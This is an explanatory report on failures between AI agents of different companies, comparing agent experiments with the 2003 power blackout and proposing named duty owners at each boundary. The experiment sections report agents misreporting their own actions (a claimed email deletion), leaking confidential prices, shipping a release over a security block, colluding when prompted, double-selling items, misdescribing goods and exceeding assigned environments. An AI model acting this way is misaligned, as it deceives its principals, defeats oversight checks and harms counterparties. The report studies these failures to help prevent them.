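# Failures at the boundaries between independently operated AI agents, and who owns them

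## Agents, operators and the boundaries between them

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents for purchasing, customer service and programming, and some of these agents now deal with agents that other companies run. When such an exchange goes wrong, the fault may not lie in either agent alone, and both companies may see too little of the exchange to find it. The questions of who should prevent such failures and who should pay for them are fairly new for AI, but electric power companies have faced them for decades while jointly running one connected system.

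Suppose a chain of cafés has an agent that buys paper cups, and a packaging manufacturer has an agent that sells them. The chain needs the cups in its shops by 1 June, when a promotion starts, so its agent asks for delivery by that date. In the manufacturer's systems, "delivery" means the day the goods leave the factory. The manufacturer's agent quotes a price for a rush job, the chain's agent accepts, and both record the same quantity, price and date. The cups reach the shops on 5 June. The chain has paid extra for cups that arrived late, and the manufacturer has delayed another customer's order for a job that ended in a complaint. Neither company wanted that deal, and each can show from its own log that its agent acted correctly.

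Even when two agents fill in the same form, a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to each, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government. Experiments with current models have also produced bad bargains. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated contracts for simulated buyers and sellers. Of 175 valid agreements, 73 matched on paper, but some other contract would have made at least one side better off without making the other worse off. In a separate task, a client's agent and a vendor's agent settled a claim over poor service for $24,000. The settlement passed every check on the outcome, although the vendor's agent had disclosed facts about the cause that it was supposed to keep confidential.

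The café chain and the manufacturer are both operators, organisations that run an agent and control its tools, permissions and logs. Each is also a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. One party often fills both roles, but when a shopper uses a technology company's personal agent, the shopper is the principal and the company is the operator. A model vendor does not add another agent, since Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the organisation that deploys its model as jointly deploying one agent. The boundary is the point where messages, data, commitments or effects pass from one operator's agents to another's, and a handoff is one passage of a task, claim or instruction across it. The cup order took at least three handoffs (request, quote and acceptance), and the meaning of "delivery" changed at the first.

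### How agents of different operators reach each other

The best-known purpose-built channel is the Agent2Agent Protocol, or A2A. Google announced it in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an exchange works. The chain's agent would first fetch the manufacturer's agent card, a machine-readable file that is normally at a standard web address. The card lists the agent's skills, the formats it accepts and the ways a caller can prove its identity. The chain's agent then authenticates itself and sends a message. The manufacturer's agent either replies at once or opens a task with its own identifier. The task moves through fixed states: submitted, working, perhaps paused for more input or authorisation, and finally completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The result comes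 back as a document, an image or structured data. The caller can see what the remote agent returns, but not its reasoning, memory or tools.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) instead connects an agent to a tool or data source, such as a search function or a customer database. The agent's software sends a request that names the tool and supplies the inputs, and a server returns the result. This kind of connection is by far the more common. In July 2026 the project's own announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

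A tool server run by another company is also a boundary, but there the caller is responsible for interpreting the data. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the data company Eon distinguish MCP from A2A by who decides what an answer means. An MCP server returns rows of data and leaves the caller to interpret them. An agent reached through A2A chooses the tables, applies its own definition of the quantity requested and returns a conclusion. If the café chain read the manufacturer's stock table through MCP, it would have to work out what "available" meant. Over A2A, the manufacturer's agent would decide that, and the chain might never learn which definition it used.

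Agents can also affect each other with no agent protocol between them. For example, a shopper's agent fills in a retailer's web form, and the retailer's service agent processes it. Pricing systems at rival retailers react to each other's listed prices many times a day without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues call the medium that agents share a "substrate", whether it is a network, a protocol or a file system. They count indirect influence through it as a link between agents.

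### What a protocol settles and what it leaves open

A2A specifies the format of a message, its delivery, the method of authentication and the states a task can be in, so two companies no longer need to write custom code for every pair of agents. But the cup order could have gone through A2A flawlessly and still failed, because the protocol has a place for a date but doesn't define what has to happen by then. Luca Muscariello, a Cisco engineer quoted in the Linux Foundation's press release *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), calls A2A "the syntactic layer" and describes richer semantics as a future development. His description is better than the press release's own claim elsewhere that A2A provides "a common semantic model".

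A2A also leaves open whether what agents tell each other is true. Shekkizhar and colleagues found nothing in the protocol that reconciles the facts two agents act on or the records they file. When they replaced A2A with a direct relay of messages, outcomes did not change systematically, which is what one would expect if the problem lies in the content of the messages.

Agent cards can carry a cryptographic signature, and AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that this lets a caller confirm that the card came from the web domain it claims. The signature guards against a forged card, but it does not show that the manufacturer had authorized its agent to accept rush orders. Eon's engineers found a related gap in A2A, which has no dedicated place to record which employee is asking. The answering agent needs to know this because Eon's definition of an "active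 customer" can vary by team and region. The engineers put the employee's identity into an identifier meant for grouping messages. They note that this workaround holds because Eon owns both ends, which nobody does when the agents belong to two companies.

Eon also wrote its own extension to carry provenance, the record of where an answer came from, so that a second person could check it. AGNTCY reports that, under the A2A protocol's guide, developers should treat extension data from an outside party as untrusted input. Even if the manufacturer attached a full account of how its agent arrived at a delivery date, the café chain would still have to decide whether to believe it.

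### How much of this happens yet

The Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organisations supporting A2A in April 2026, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built the protocol into their cloud platforms. The first stable version came out in March, and by November, according to Rijo, version 1.0.1 was current and 1.1 was a release candidate. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Some of that use crosses company lines. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gives the example of WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, which is connecting to the phone assistants of Huawei and other manufacturers so that users can start a message or call through the assistant.

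Counts of actual use are much lower. Rijo finds only 5 of 22 AI firms using the protocol. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a tally by the software directory APIs.io, lists 421 providers that publish an agent card, 258 of them with cards that conform to the specification. A published card does not show that any outside agent has ever called. Even Dougherty (2026), a developer who recommends A2A, wrote in September in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that it "continues to have low usage" and that the most advanced multi-agent work takes place on a single machine.

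Reid and colleagues heard much the same in mid-2026 from marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. Organisations had many agents but rarely connected them by design, even internally, and the agents that faced outsiders worked within tight limits. Walmart's purchasing agents, supplied by Pactum, negotiate with suppliers at scale, but the suppliers are people. So only the buyer's side of the cup deal is already ordinary business. Payments are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which went live in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. For now, failures between different operators' agents are better documented in experiments than in commerce.

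### Three settings, and a shrinking reach

What an operator can do about a failure depends on who else is in the system. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions, controls the medium the agents share and has authority over every safeguard. If the café chain's purchasing agent had misread a message from the chain's own stock agent, one team could have opened both logs, corrected the definition and run the task again.

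Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, which they may have negotiated among themselves or accepted from a marketplace. The agreement includes contractual terms on obligations, disputes and the allocation of liability, as well as technical arrangements such as common message formats, identity systems and shared monitoring. Each operator still governs its own agents but cannot inspect those of other operators. It also cannot link its logs to theirs unless somebody builds a way to do so. If its agent commits it to a purchase, it cannot undo the purchase alone. It has to ask the other side, invoke the contract or go to court, all of which happen at human speed.

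Open environments have no common authority. An operator may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or whether the counterparty is an agent. Reid and colleagues advise operators to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. An operator that deploys there anyway can restrict its agent so tightly that no counterparty could get it to do much damage. If the operator wants a more capable agent, it has to rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation, and their infrastructure is still largely immature.

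Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters one of these settings by deciding to deploy there, but their own warning about customer service suggests that this isn't always true. A company may build a service agent for human customers and govern it as a single agent. If a customer then sends an agent to make a request, the company has a boundary between agents that it did not choose and may have no way of noticing.

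### Two senses of owning a failure

When the cups arrive late, the two companies will argue about who owns the mistake, and they may be arguing about different things. One question is which company should have checked, before the agents committed, that "delivery" meant the same thing on both sides. A duty owner is the party that an agreement names in advance as responsible for performing a given duty at a boundary. The other question is which company bears the cost of the rush premium and the spoiled promotion. Liability is the legal obligation to bear a loss after harm has happened.

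The duty to prevent a failure and the liability for it can fall on different parties. A marketplace that hosts both agents may be best placed to enforce one definition of delivery, while the sales contract makes the manufacturer pay for late goods. Liability alone is not enough to prevent failures, because a company that expects to pay will guard only against the risk it can see, and at a boundary each company sees about half of it.

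Investigators of a major power failure recommended separating the duty to act from liability for acting. A company that runs part of a power grid, a grid operator, must sometimes deliberately cut off some of its customers to save the rest of the system, a step known as load shedding. After a blackout that affected an area of some 50 million people, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) recommended shielding those who shed load under approved guidelines from liability or retaliation.

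### The grid as a comparison

The Task Force described the North American grid as "one large, interconnected machine", and nearly 3,500 utility organisations had a part in it. Strictly, there are three such machines, with only a few small links between them. Electricity is hard to store in bulk, and it divides among all the available paths according to physics, not contracts, so a sale between two companies can load the wires of a third. In 2004 the continent had about 140 control areas, each with a single grid operator that balanced supply and demand in real time. The operators were overseen by 18 reliability coordinators. A reliability coordinator monitors a wide area of the grid and may instruct the grid operators within it, though in 2003 some coordinators had much weaker authority than others.

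The central rule of daily grid operation, the N-1 criterion, is that losing any single element, even the most important generator or line, must not start a cascade. In a cascade, each failure overloads the next part of a connected system or gives it wrong information, as when one line drops out and its current shifts to neighbouring lines that then drop out too. After losing an element, the operator has at most 30 minutes to make the grid able to survive another loss. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), called the North American Electric Reliability Council until 2007, writes and enforces the reliability standards. It was founded in 1968, three years after a large blackout in the Northeast, and at the time of the 2003 blackout it still relied on reciprocity and peer pressure to get companies to comply. The grid is a useful comparison for AI agents because separate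 companies have run it as one system for decades, and public investigators have traced some of its largest failures to the borders between them.

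## How agents of different operators fail together in experiments

After the late cup order, each company could read only its own agent's log. Researchers who run both sides of an exchange can read every log, so their experiments are the best evidence on how such failures happen. Shekkizhar and colleagues, a team led by Salesforce, published the broadest catalogue of these failures in October 2026, based on more than 2,500 recorded runs across 488 scenarios. In every scenario, agents acting for different principals had to finish a job that none of them could finish alone.

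### How the Salesforce study worked

Each agent ran in its own container, a sealed software environment with its own documents, credentials, tools and network access. No agent could open another's files. Agents could communicate only through a message relay outside the containers, which gave each agent a directory of the others and let it send messages and wait for replies. The exchange ended when a lead agent filed the final result.

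Each agent combined a model with a harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions. The researchers ran Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra in Codex, and Grok 4.6 in Cursor. They could change the scenario, the protocol, the harness or the model while holding the other three fixed.

The scenarios belonged to eight families. In four, the principals wanted the same result: legal drafting (224 scenarios), database requests at a growing company (83), customer records (48) and risk management (19). Their interests partly diverged in software engineering (46) and security incidents (10), and conflicted in commerce (32) and contract negotiation (26). The agents failed even in the cooperative scenarios, which made up more than three quarters of the total.

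The researchers scored each run in three layers. The environment layer recorded what every agent did, such as the tools it called and the files it wrote. The outcome layer tested whether the filed result was correct, using software tests, database checks or, for legal work, a language model applying a marking scheme. For the conduct layer, another language model read each agent's messages and scored them out of ten for leaks, disloyalty to the principal, failures to verify and misrepresentation. The environment records matter most for failures at a boundary, because an outsider without them cannot tell an honest mistake from a lie. When an agent told its counterpart that a document was missing, for example, the researchers could check whether it was.

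The team derived 20 failure modes in four categories from the logs. Software tagged events such as a filing made before a reply arrived. The researchers then regrouped the tags until the categories stopped changing, and checked the consequential ones against the container records.

### Four categories of failure

The discovery and delegation category covers agents that never find the counterpart they need, or find it and fail to use what it sends. In one legal task, the lead agent had to draft a fee letter from a folder that held two documents. The task also depended on documents outside the folder, including a commitment letter that another agent in the directory had. The lead contacted none of the three agents listed, drafted the fee letter without the missing documents and reported the commitment letter as unavailable. It scored 0.74 out of 1. In 46 runs, leads running in Codex sent no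 messages and never mentioned the other agents.

Whether a lead contacted other agents depended mainly on how its task was worded. If the task named the documents that the other agents held, the lead usually wrote to them. If it didn't, leads sent fewer messages, even though the directory was just as easy to open. In one exception, a lead noticed that four of its eight attached documents were missing and asked another agent for them unprompted. Tests that tell an agent whom to ask give little evidence of whether it would ask without being told.

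Even when agents contacted each other, they could still fail to pass on what they learned. In a customer-records task, a coordinating agent asked the legal agent for its review of a discount. The legal agent's review included a 12-month limit on price protection and a 7% cap on renewal increases. The coordinator never passed the review to the agent that kept the customer database, and the recorded decision lacked those terms.

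The grounding and consistency category covers agents that act on mistaken beliefs about what the other side has, and parties whose records disagree when they should match. In one run, an agent writing a zoning report stated that nobody had supplied the relevant extracts from the local ordinance, so it took every standard from a second-hand summary. The only other agent had the extracts and never received a message. The report scored 0.91. In a simulated security incident, the incident commander and the forensic analyst filed reports that gave different origins for the same attack, and each report passed its own validation.

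Lead agents also often filed before the agents they had written to could answer, and more often in larger teams. In one market-share analysis, which scored 0.95, the specialist with the key expert report finished its assessment after the lead had closed the exchange.

Some agents did reconcile their records. In a cloud-computing negotiation, the buyer's agent restated the dates, monthly commitment and discount before filing, and asked the seller's agent to object if anything differed. Both filed the same terms. In the cup order, the two companies' dates already agreed, so restating the terms would have worked only if one agent had also written out what had to happen by 1 June.

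The verification category covers claims that an agent accepts without checking, or doubts but acts on anyway. In one case, a shopper's agent needed eight tents by a deadline. The merchant's agent, which the researchers had assigned a concealing role, replied that it had two display tents and that the rest depended on a factory restock 18 days away. The shopper's agent found a public shipping board that listed cartons of the same tent due to leave the warehouse. It told the merchant's agent that this account did not make sense and asked how many tents were in stock. The merchant's agent had 40 but declined to say. The shopper's agent then recorded that no purchase was possible.

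No run in the collection showed an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Shekkizhar and colleagues also write, more strongly, that no agent verifies a peer's claim on its own initiative, but their traces don't quite support that. The shopper's agent compared the merchant's claim with a public record and challenged it, and other agents reran calculations. But these agents did not fetch the disputed fact again or change course because of a contradiction they found.

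An agent's unchecked claim can make a whole group stop trying. Asked for the result of the 2026 World Cup final, one agent replied that its web tools were blocked. One tool was blocked, but the agent had another working connection that it never tried. The run scored zero. In runs like this one, the agents could agree that none of them had access, and then none of them tried again.

Agents did run checks where the procedure required them. When one software team handed a trained model to another, the release agent had to compare the model's outputs with reference values. The first submission failed by a wide margin, and the release agent approved the model only after later versions matched. The researchers conclude that a system of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless checks are built into the protocol or procedure.

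The conduct and fidelity category covers agents that act against their principal's interests or break the rules of the exchange. In one commercial lease negotiation, the seller's agent had instructions not to reveal its reservation price, the worst price its principal would accept. After the agents settled the terms, it confirmed them by sending the buyer's agent its whole record, including the $350,000 reservation price, but the agreement still passed every outcome check.

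That leak happened without encouragement, but the researchers had built other misconduct into the scenarios. In a software release, the release agent had private instructions to ship. A security agent asked it for evidence about a suspected malicious component, received none and filed a decision to block the release. The release agent filed a decision to ship anyway, and the system had no way to enforce the block. In a simulated car market, some buyers' agents received prompts that encouraged collusion. In one run, the Codex and Cursor agents agreed which of them would bid, while the Opus and Sonnet agents refused. Without such prompts, no model colluded. Some agents that could not reach a goal by permitted means also went beyond the environment assigned to them.

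Withholding information is hard to score from messages alone, because it can serve the task or undermine it. A negotiator that keeps its price limit secret is doing its job, but a release agent that keeps evidence from the security team is defeating the check it is supposed to pass. The judge also has to know what each principal wanted and what the rules of the exchange required.

### What the outcome scores missed

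The $24,000 settlement between a client and a vendor passed its outcome checks even though the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information. To justify refusing credit for one incident, the agent, running Sonnet in Claude Code, told the client's agent that the client's own traffic had made a maintenance window overrun. It had been instructed to keep that finding confidential. Both agents then filed matching credits and a promise of 99.95% uptime. The ten checks, five for each side, covered things such as whether the credit was within limits and whether the records agreed.

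The conduct judge gave the vendor's agent 4 out of 10 for disclosure. Higher scores appear to mean worse conduct, because the agent that leaked the $350,000 limit received a 9. None of the ten checks covered confidentiality, so they missed the leak. A company that judges its agents by whether deals close and records match would miss it for the same reason.

Agents can also agree on a poor bargain. The 73 matching contracts that could have been worth more to the two sides combined make up about 42% of the valid agreements. One software negotiation shows how this may happen. The seller's agent had a floor of $16,000 and accepted a first offer of $17,400, although its own files described another term that would have gained its principal more. The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show that people would have found the better contract.

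In the legal tasks, replacing the lead agent changed the score considerably, while replacing the specialists produced about as many gains as losses. Longer documents also tended to score higher. A lead could therefore ignore every other agent, write at length from its own files and still score well, as happened with the zoning report.

Shekkizhar and colleagues used analysis agents for part of the catalogue's tagging. People validated as much as they could, but the researchers accept that they will have missed some failures. Each model ran in a fixed harness, with every Anthropic model in Claude Code, so a difference between Opus and GPT agents may come from the surrounding software. The researchers therefore claim to show which failures occur, but not how often. The scenarios may also be unrepresentative, since legal drafting supplied nearly half of them and nobody knows what share of real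 exchanges between companies would resemble it.

### Agents with owners on a live server

The Salesforce scenarios ended when the lead filed. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) kept six agents running for two weeks in February 2026 and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email account and lasting memory, and could run commands and edit its own instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had several owners and interacted with each other and with people who owned none of them.

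One experiment produced a failure that testing a single agent would not reveal. A researcher asked two agents to reply to each other's messages. They kept replying for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which providers measure and bill a model's work. One agent also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. Both agents followed their instructions, which included no stopping point.

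Agents also misreported their own actions. One agent, asked to delete a confidential email, disabled its mail program and reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox. The agent later published its version of events on a social network for agents, and an agent from outside the laboratory listed it as a credential thief. The laboratory had no agreement with this outside party.

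Agents also influenced each other. An outsider gained control of one agent's standing rules, and that agent shared them with a different owner's agent without being asked. Shapira and colleagues point out that the same openness let agents teach each other useful skills. One agent explained to another how it downloaded research papers. The second tried the instructions, found that its machine had different software, reported the errors and got a working method.

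Such exchanges seem to contradict the Salesforce finding on verification, since the second agent tested the download instructions the first had given it. The same two agents also received similar requests from one researcher, and one complied while the other refused. When they discussed the requests, the agent that had refused described them as a pattern of manipulation, and the other changed its policy. However, the two agents had the same owner and no reason to mislead each other. Faulty download instructions also fail visibly when an agent tries them, whereas a false statement about warehouse stock produces no error.

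Agreement between the two agents also did not always mean much. When a message claimed that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, both agents correctly rejected it. But both confirmed their judgement by messaging the account whose ownership was in doubt, and each then treated the other's agreement as support. If the warning had been true, both would have wrongly rejected it.

Shapira and colleagues looked for single counterexamples, which prove that a weakness exists but don't show how common it is. People also started most of the agents' actions, partly because the scheduling software often failed. A larger live test supports the general point about pairs and groups. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) found that the reliability of individual agents did not predict the behaviour of a network of more than 100 agents, each acting for a person.

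### Agents that trade

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. In December 2025 the company interviewed 69 employees about things they wanted to buy and sell, gave each an agent with $100 to spend, and let the agents trade for a week without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met and exchanged the goods. They rated the deals at about 4 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Almost half said they would pay for such a service.

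The company also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, some employees had an agent running Opus 4.5 and others had one running the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. The median price in these markets was $12. On average, the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was selling and $2.45 less when Opus was buying. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06.

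The participants' satisfaction with *Project Deal* is encouraging, but it is a weak test of whether an agent served its principal well. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues and had little reason to cheat. One company supplied and ran every agent, so the experiment had separate principals but only one operator.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a less friendly market, in which 100 agents listed second-hand goods, haggled and confirmed sales over 30 days. For each of five models, the researchers then copied the market, put that model in charge of 20 agents and ran the copy for another week. The models were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully.

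Under those instructions, all five models tried to promise one item to several buyers. A GPT-5.5 seller, for example, promised its only tablet to two people. Each sale looked sound to its buyer, who could not see the other one. Sales targets and deadlines raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107, although the new instructions did not tell the agents to break any rules. The platform contributed to the problem by not reserving an item when a seller accepted an offer. Wang and her colleagues chose that design to imitate markets in which people arrange sales by message. A platform that reserved items would presumably have prevented many of the double promises.

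Here too, a completed sale was a poor measure of success. Under ordinary instructions, 27% of agreed deals were completed but linked to at least one failure by a tested agent, such as a double promise, a disclosure of personal details or a confirmation before delivery. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share of tested sellers' deals completed with a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%, while the platform's overall completion rate fell only from 86% to 83%.

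Instructing agents to exploit others also raised simulated earnings, from $20 to $33 per agent per week. Wang and colleagues then recalculated earnings, assuming that inspection before confirmation always exposed missing or misdescribed items and that buyers refused them. Average earnings were then $17.65 under honest instructions and $18.18 under exploitative ones, so nearly all of the gain disappeared. Real inspections would miss some faults, but the calculation agrees with the Salesforce finding that checks work better when they are part of the procedure than when they are left to each agent.

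### Where the studies agree and conflict

In all of these experiments, agents could finish a task without serving their principal. Some of the Salesforce runs reached correct settlements but leaked information. In *BazaarBench*, agents completed sales of goods that did not exist, and in *Project Deal*, sellers were content with their deals even though they could have got more money. The laboratory agents reported deletions that had not happened. An operator that checks only whether tasks were completed would have counted most of these as successes.

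The studies differ on how far improving the models will help, but capability clearly affects the bargain itself. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that users with weaker agents lost significant sums to users with stronger ones. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that some agents in that study also overspent their users' budgets, and some reached deadlock when a deal would have suited both sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared supply-chain bargaining with a theoretical model of rational negotiators. It found that more capable language models realised more of the possible gain and more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off than it would have been with no deal.

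Conduct did not follow the same pattern. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that skill at capturing value and willingness to collude varied independently. In *BazaarBench*, GPT-5.4 exploited other traders far more than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini when told to, while the smaller model listed goods it did not own about as often whether or not it was told to exploit others. Stronger models may therefore avoid some of the 73 poor bargains without doing much to prevent leaks or double promises, so operators have reason to measure bargaining skill and conduct separately.

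None of these experiments had independent operators. The Salesforce containers imitate the boundary well because agents could not see into each other's containers, but one team set up all of them and could read all the logs. Real operators would also have separate contracts, lawyers and staff, which might catch some of these failures or make them harder to resolve. An operator can use this evidence to decide what to look for at a boundary, but the experiments are too artificial to estimate how often the failures will occur.

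### Matching agent failures to failures on the grid

The 2003 blackout began in the area of FirstEnergy, an Ohio grid operator, and the U.S.-Canada Task Force traced part of it to information that was not passed between companies. Several of the agent failures resemble what the investigators found, but not those that depend on someone wanting to deceive or gain at another's expense, because none of the companies stood to profit from the blackout. "None" in the table means that the blackout investigation offers no counterpart, not that power companies never mislead each other.

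| Failure on the grid | Failure between agents | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy did not warn its neighbours of an emergency on its system | A lead agent never contacts the agent that has the document it needs | Partly: FirstEnergy failed to tell, and the agent fails to ask |
| Two reliability coordinators had no joint procedure for trouble near their shared border | A coordinator obtains a legal review and never passes it to the agent that keeps the records | Well: nobody had settled who must pass on what |
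| A reliability coordinator's computer model lacked the current state of a line outside its area | An agent works from a second-hand summary while another agent has the original | Well |
| FirstEnergy's control room saw a normal system while its neighbours saw lines fail | Two agents file conflicting accounts of one incident | Well |
| FirstEnergy's staff did not act on telephone warnings from other companies | An agent notices a contradiction and proceeds as if it had not | Partly: the staff discounted true warnings, and the agents accepted false assurances |
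| Some reliability coordinators had weak authority over grid operators | A security agent's decision to block a release has no force | Well |
| A sale between two companies can load the lines of a third | A seller promises one item to two buyers | Partly: each deal looks sound alone, but the physical cause is different |
| None | An agent leaks its principal's secrets | No counterpart |
| None | An agent misrepresents facts or its own actions | No counterpart |
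| None | Agents collude against the rules of a market | No counterpart |

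## Giving every duty at a boundary one owner

When the 2003 blackout began, two reliability coordinators had no joint procedure for trouble near their shared border. Companies that connect their agents can easily end up in the same position. A2A carries their messages, but the protocol does not decide which company has to check a claim or stop a bad order. Operators can settle that in advance, in five steps:

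1. List the boundaries, including web forms and shared files as well as agent protocols.
2. List the duties at each boundary. Six come up almost everywhere: authenticate the other agent, check its claims, monitor the exchange, stop it if it goes wrong, notify anyone affected and preserve the records.
3. Name one duty owner for each duty. The owner is an organisation with a contact person, because an agreement binds organisations and not their agents.
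4. Name who decides when owners disagree, and what everyone does until the decision comes.
5. Look for duties that nobody holds. If the boundaries are the rows of a table and the duties are its columns, an empty cell is a gap, and a cell with two names is a future dispute.

Reid and colleagues carry out the fifth step for the field as a whole. They identify who can act on each risk and mark the risks that fall to no existing actor. In their view, some of these gaps are ones that neither a single organisation nor a voluntary coalition can close. An operator may therefore finish with an empty cell that it cannot fill, but it can still restrict its agent at that boundary or not connect it.

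### Roles and registration on the grid

NERC assigns duties to roles, and one company can hold several roles. A transmission operator runs high-voltage lines, and a balancing authority keeps supply and demand equal within an area. A generator operator runs power plants, and a distribution provider delivers electricity to customers. Each requirement in a standard lists the roles it applies to, so a company that knows its roles can look up its duties.

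Companies do not choose whether to take part. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), registration identifies the organisations that affect reliability and notifies those that must comply, and the standards apply to them from then on. An organisation can ask for an exception, and regional bodies handle the daily work. Agents have no similar system, since publishing an agent card is voluntary and gives the publisher no duties towards anyone.

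Two companies can also split one role. NERC's Rules of Procedure let them register together under a written agreement that states which company is responsible for each requirement. Agent operators could do the same. If a technology company supplies and hosts the café chain's purchasing agent, an agreement could make the supplier responsible for keeping the logs and the chain responsible for setting the spending limit. The manufacturer would then know whom to call about each.

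A reliability coordinator directs the companies in all four roles above. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2015) gives the purpose of the standard IRO-001 as making coordinators responsible "to act or direct other entities to act". Under NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017), the companies must comply with their coordinator's operating instructions unless an instruction is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. They must also keep evidence that they complied, such as time-stamped voice recordings.

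These instructions are mandatory outside emergencies too. NERC revised the standard to replace the term "Reliability Directive" with the broader "Operating Instruction". In support, NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2014) cites the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator that approves NERC's standards. It quotes FERC's view that directives should be mandatory at all times, for example when a coordinator decides whether to keep a line in service. A rule limited to emergencies would also have let a company refuse an instruction by arguing that there was no emergency.

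### Counting the boundaries

A coordinator also reduces the number of boundaries. If *n* operators all deal with each other directly, they have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 boundaries, which is 45 for ten operators and 190 for twenty. If each operator instead makes its arrangements with a common coordinator, there are only *n* boundaries. The coordinator starts to save work at four operators, where six boundaries become four. Ten operators may still trade in 45 different pairs, but they need only ten agreements on matters such as identity, definitions and how to halt an order.

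The drawback of a coordinator is that it can be a single point of failure. If each of the 45 direct boundaries is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, an average of 0.45 pairs are cut off at any moment, and the chance of losing all 45 at once is negligible. If all messages instead pass through a coordinator that is down 1% of the time, the average is still 0.45, but all 45 pairs lose contact together. This risk is smaller when the coordinator only watches and gives instructions. On the power grid, for example, electricity keeps flowing when a coordinator's computers fail, although nobody may be watching the whole area.

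Operators can limit the damage by having more than one coordinator. Two coordinators with five operators each have ten boundaries with their operators and one with each other. A lot then depends on the boundary between the coordinators. When the western grid was preparing for several coordinators, the main question in GridSME's *Anticipating and Preparing for Multiple Reliability Coordinators in the Western Interconnection* (2018) was whether the grid would be at least as reliable once the coordinators shared responsibility across their borders.

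### When coordinators disagree

The current version of NERC's standard for that boundary, IRO-014 (*Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators*), requires each coordinator to have procedures for any activity that may affect its neighbours. The procedures must cover when and how to notify, energy shortages, voltage control, the exchange of outage information, and regular communication. Each coordinator must review its procedures every year, with no more than 15 months between reviews. For every update, it must get written agreement from all the coordinators that would have to act, and send them the new version within 30 days. A coordinator therefore cannot assign a neighbour a task in its procedures without the neighbour's consent.

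The standard also covers disagreements about whether an emergency exists. A coordinator that identifies an emergency in its area must notify the other affected coordinators. If a neighbour sees nothing wrong, every affected coordinator must still operate as though the emergency exists while they disagree. The coordinator that identified the emergency must write the plan for resolving it, and the others must carry it out, with the same exceptions for safety, equipment and law as in IRO-001. A coordinator can also ask its neighbours for help, but they are obliged to help only if it has already put its own emergency procedures into effect.

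In one of the Salesforce runs, a security agent decided to block a software release and the release agent shipped it anyway. Under a rule like this, the release agent's operator would have had to treat the threat as real and hold the software until somebody resolved the disagreement.

The rule suits the grid because a false alarm there usually does far less harm than a missed emergency, and because coordinators have little to gain from raising a false alarm. Companies that trade with each other may have a lot to gain. A buyer could declare an emergency to escape a bad bargain, or a seller could declare one to freeze a rival's order. Agent operators could adopt a weaker version of the rule, in which an alarm leads only to a temporary hold, the company that raises it has to give its reasons, and a named person can lift the hold.

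### A worked example

Suppose the café chain and the packaging manufacturer now trade through a marketplace, and a payment provider moves the money. The four parties have six boundaries between them, and each boundary has six duties, so the full table has 36 cells. The eight duties below matter most for the cup order. The assignments are one reasonable choice among several.

| Duty | Boundary | Owner | Reason |
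|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate both companies' agents | Each company and the marketplace | Marketplace | It admits the companies and can suspend them |
| Authenticate the payment request as the chain's own | Chain and payment provider | Payment provider | It can refuse to move the money |
| Check that "delivery" means arrival at the shops | Chain and manufacturer | Marketplace | It writes the order form that both agents fill in |
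| Check that the factory can meet the date | Chain and manufacturer | Manufacturer | Only the manufacturer can see its production schedule |
| Monitor the order from the factory to the shops | Chain and manufacturer | **Nobody** | The marketplace stops watching at acceptance, and the manufacturer when the goods leave |
| Stop an order before dispatch | Manufacturer and marketplace | Marketplace | It can suspend the order for both sides |
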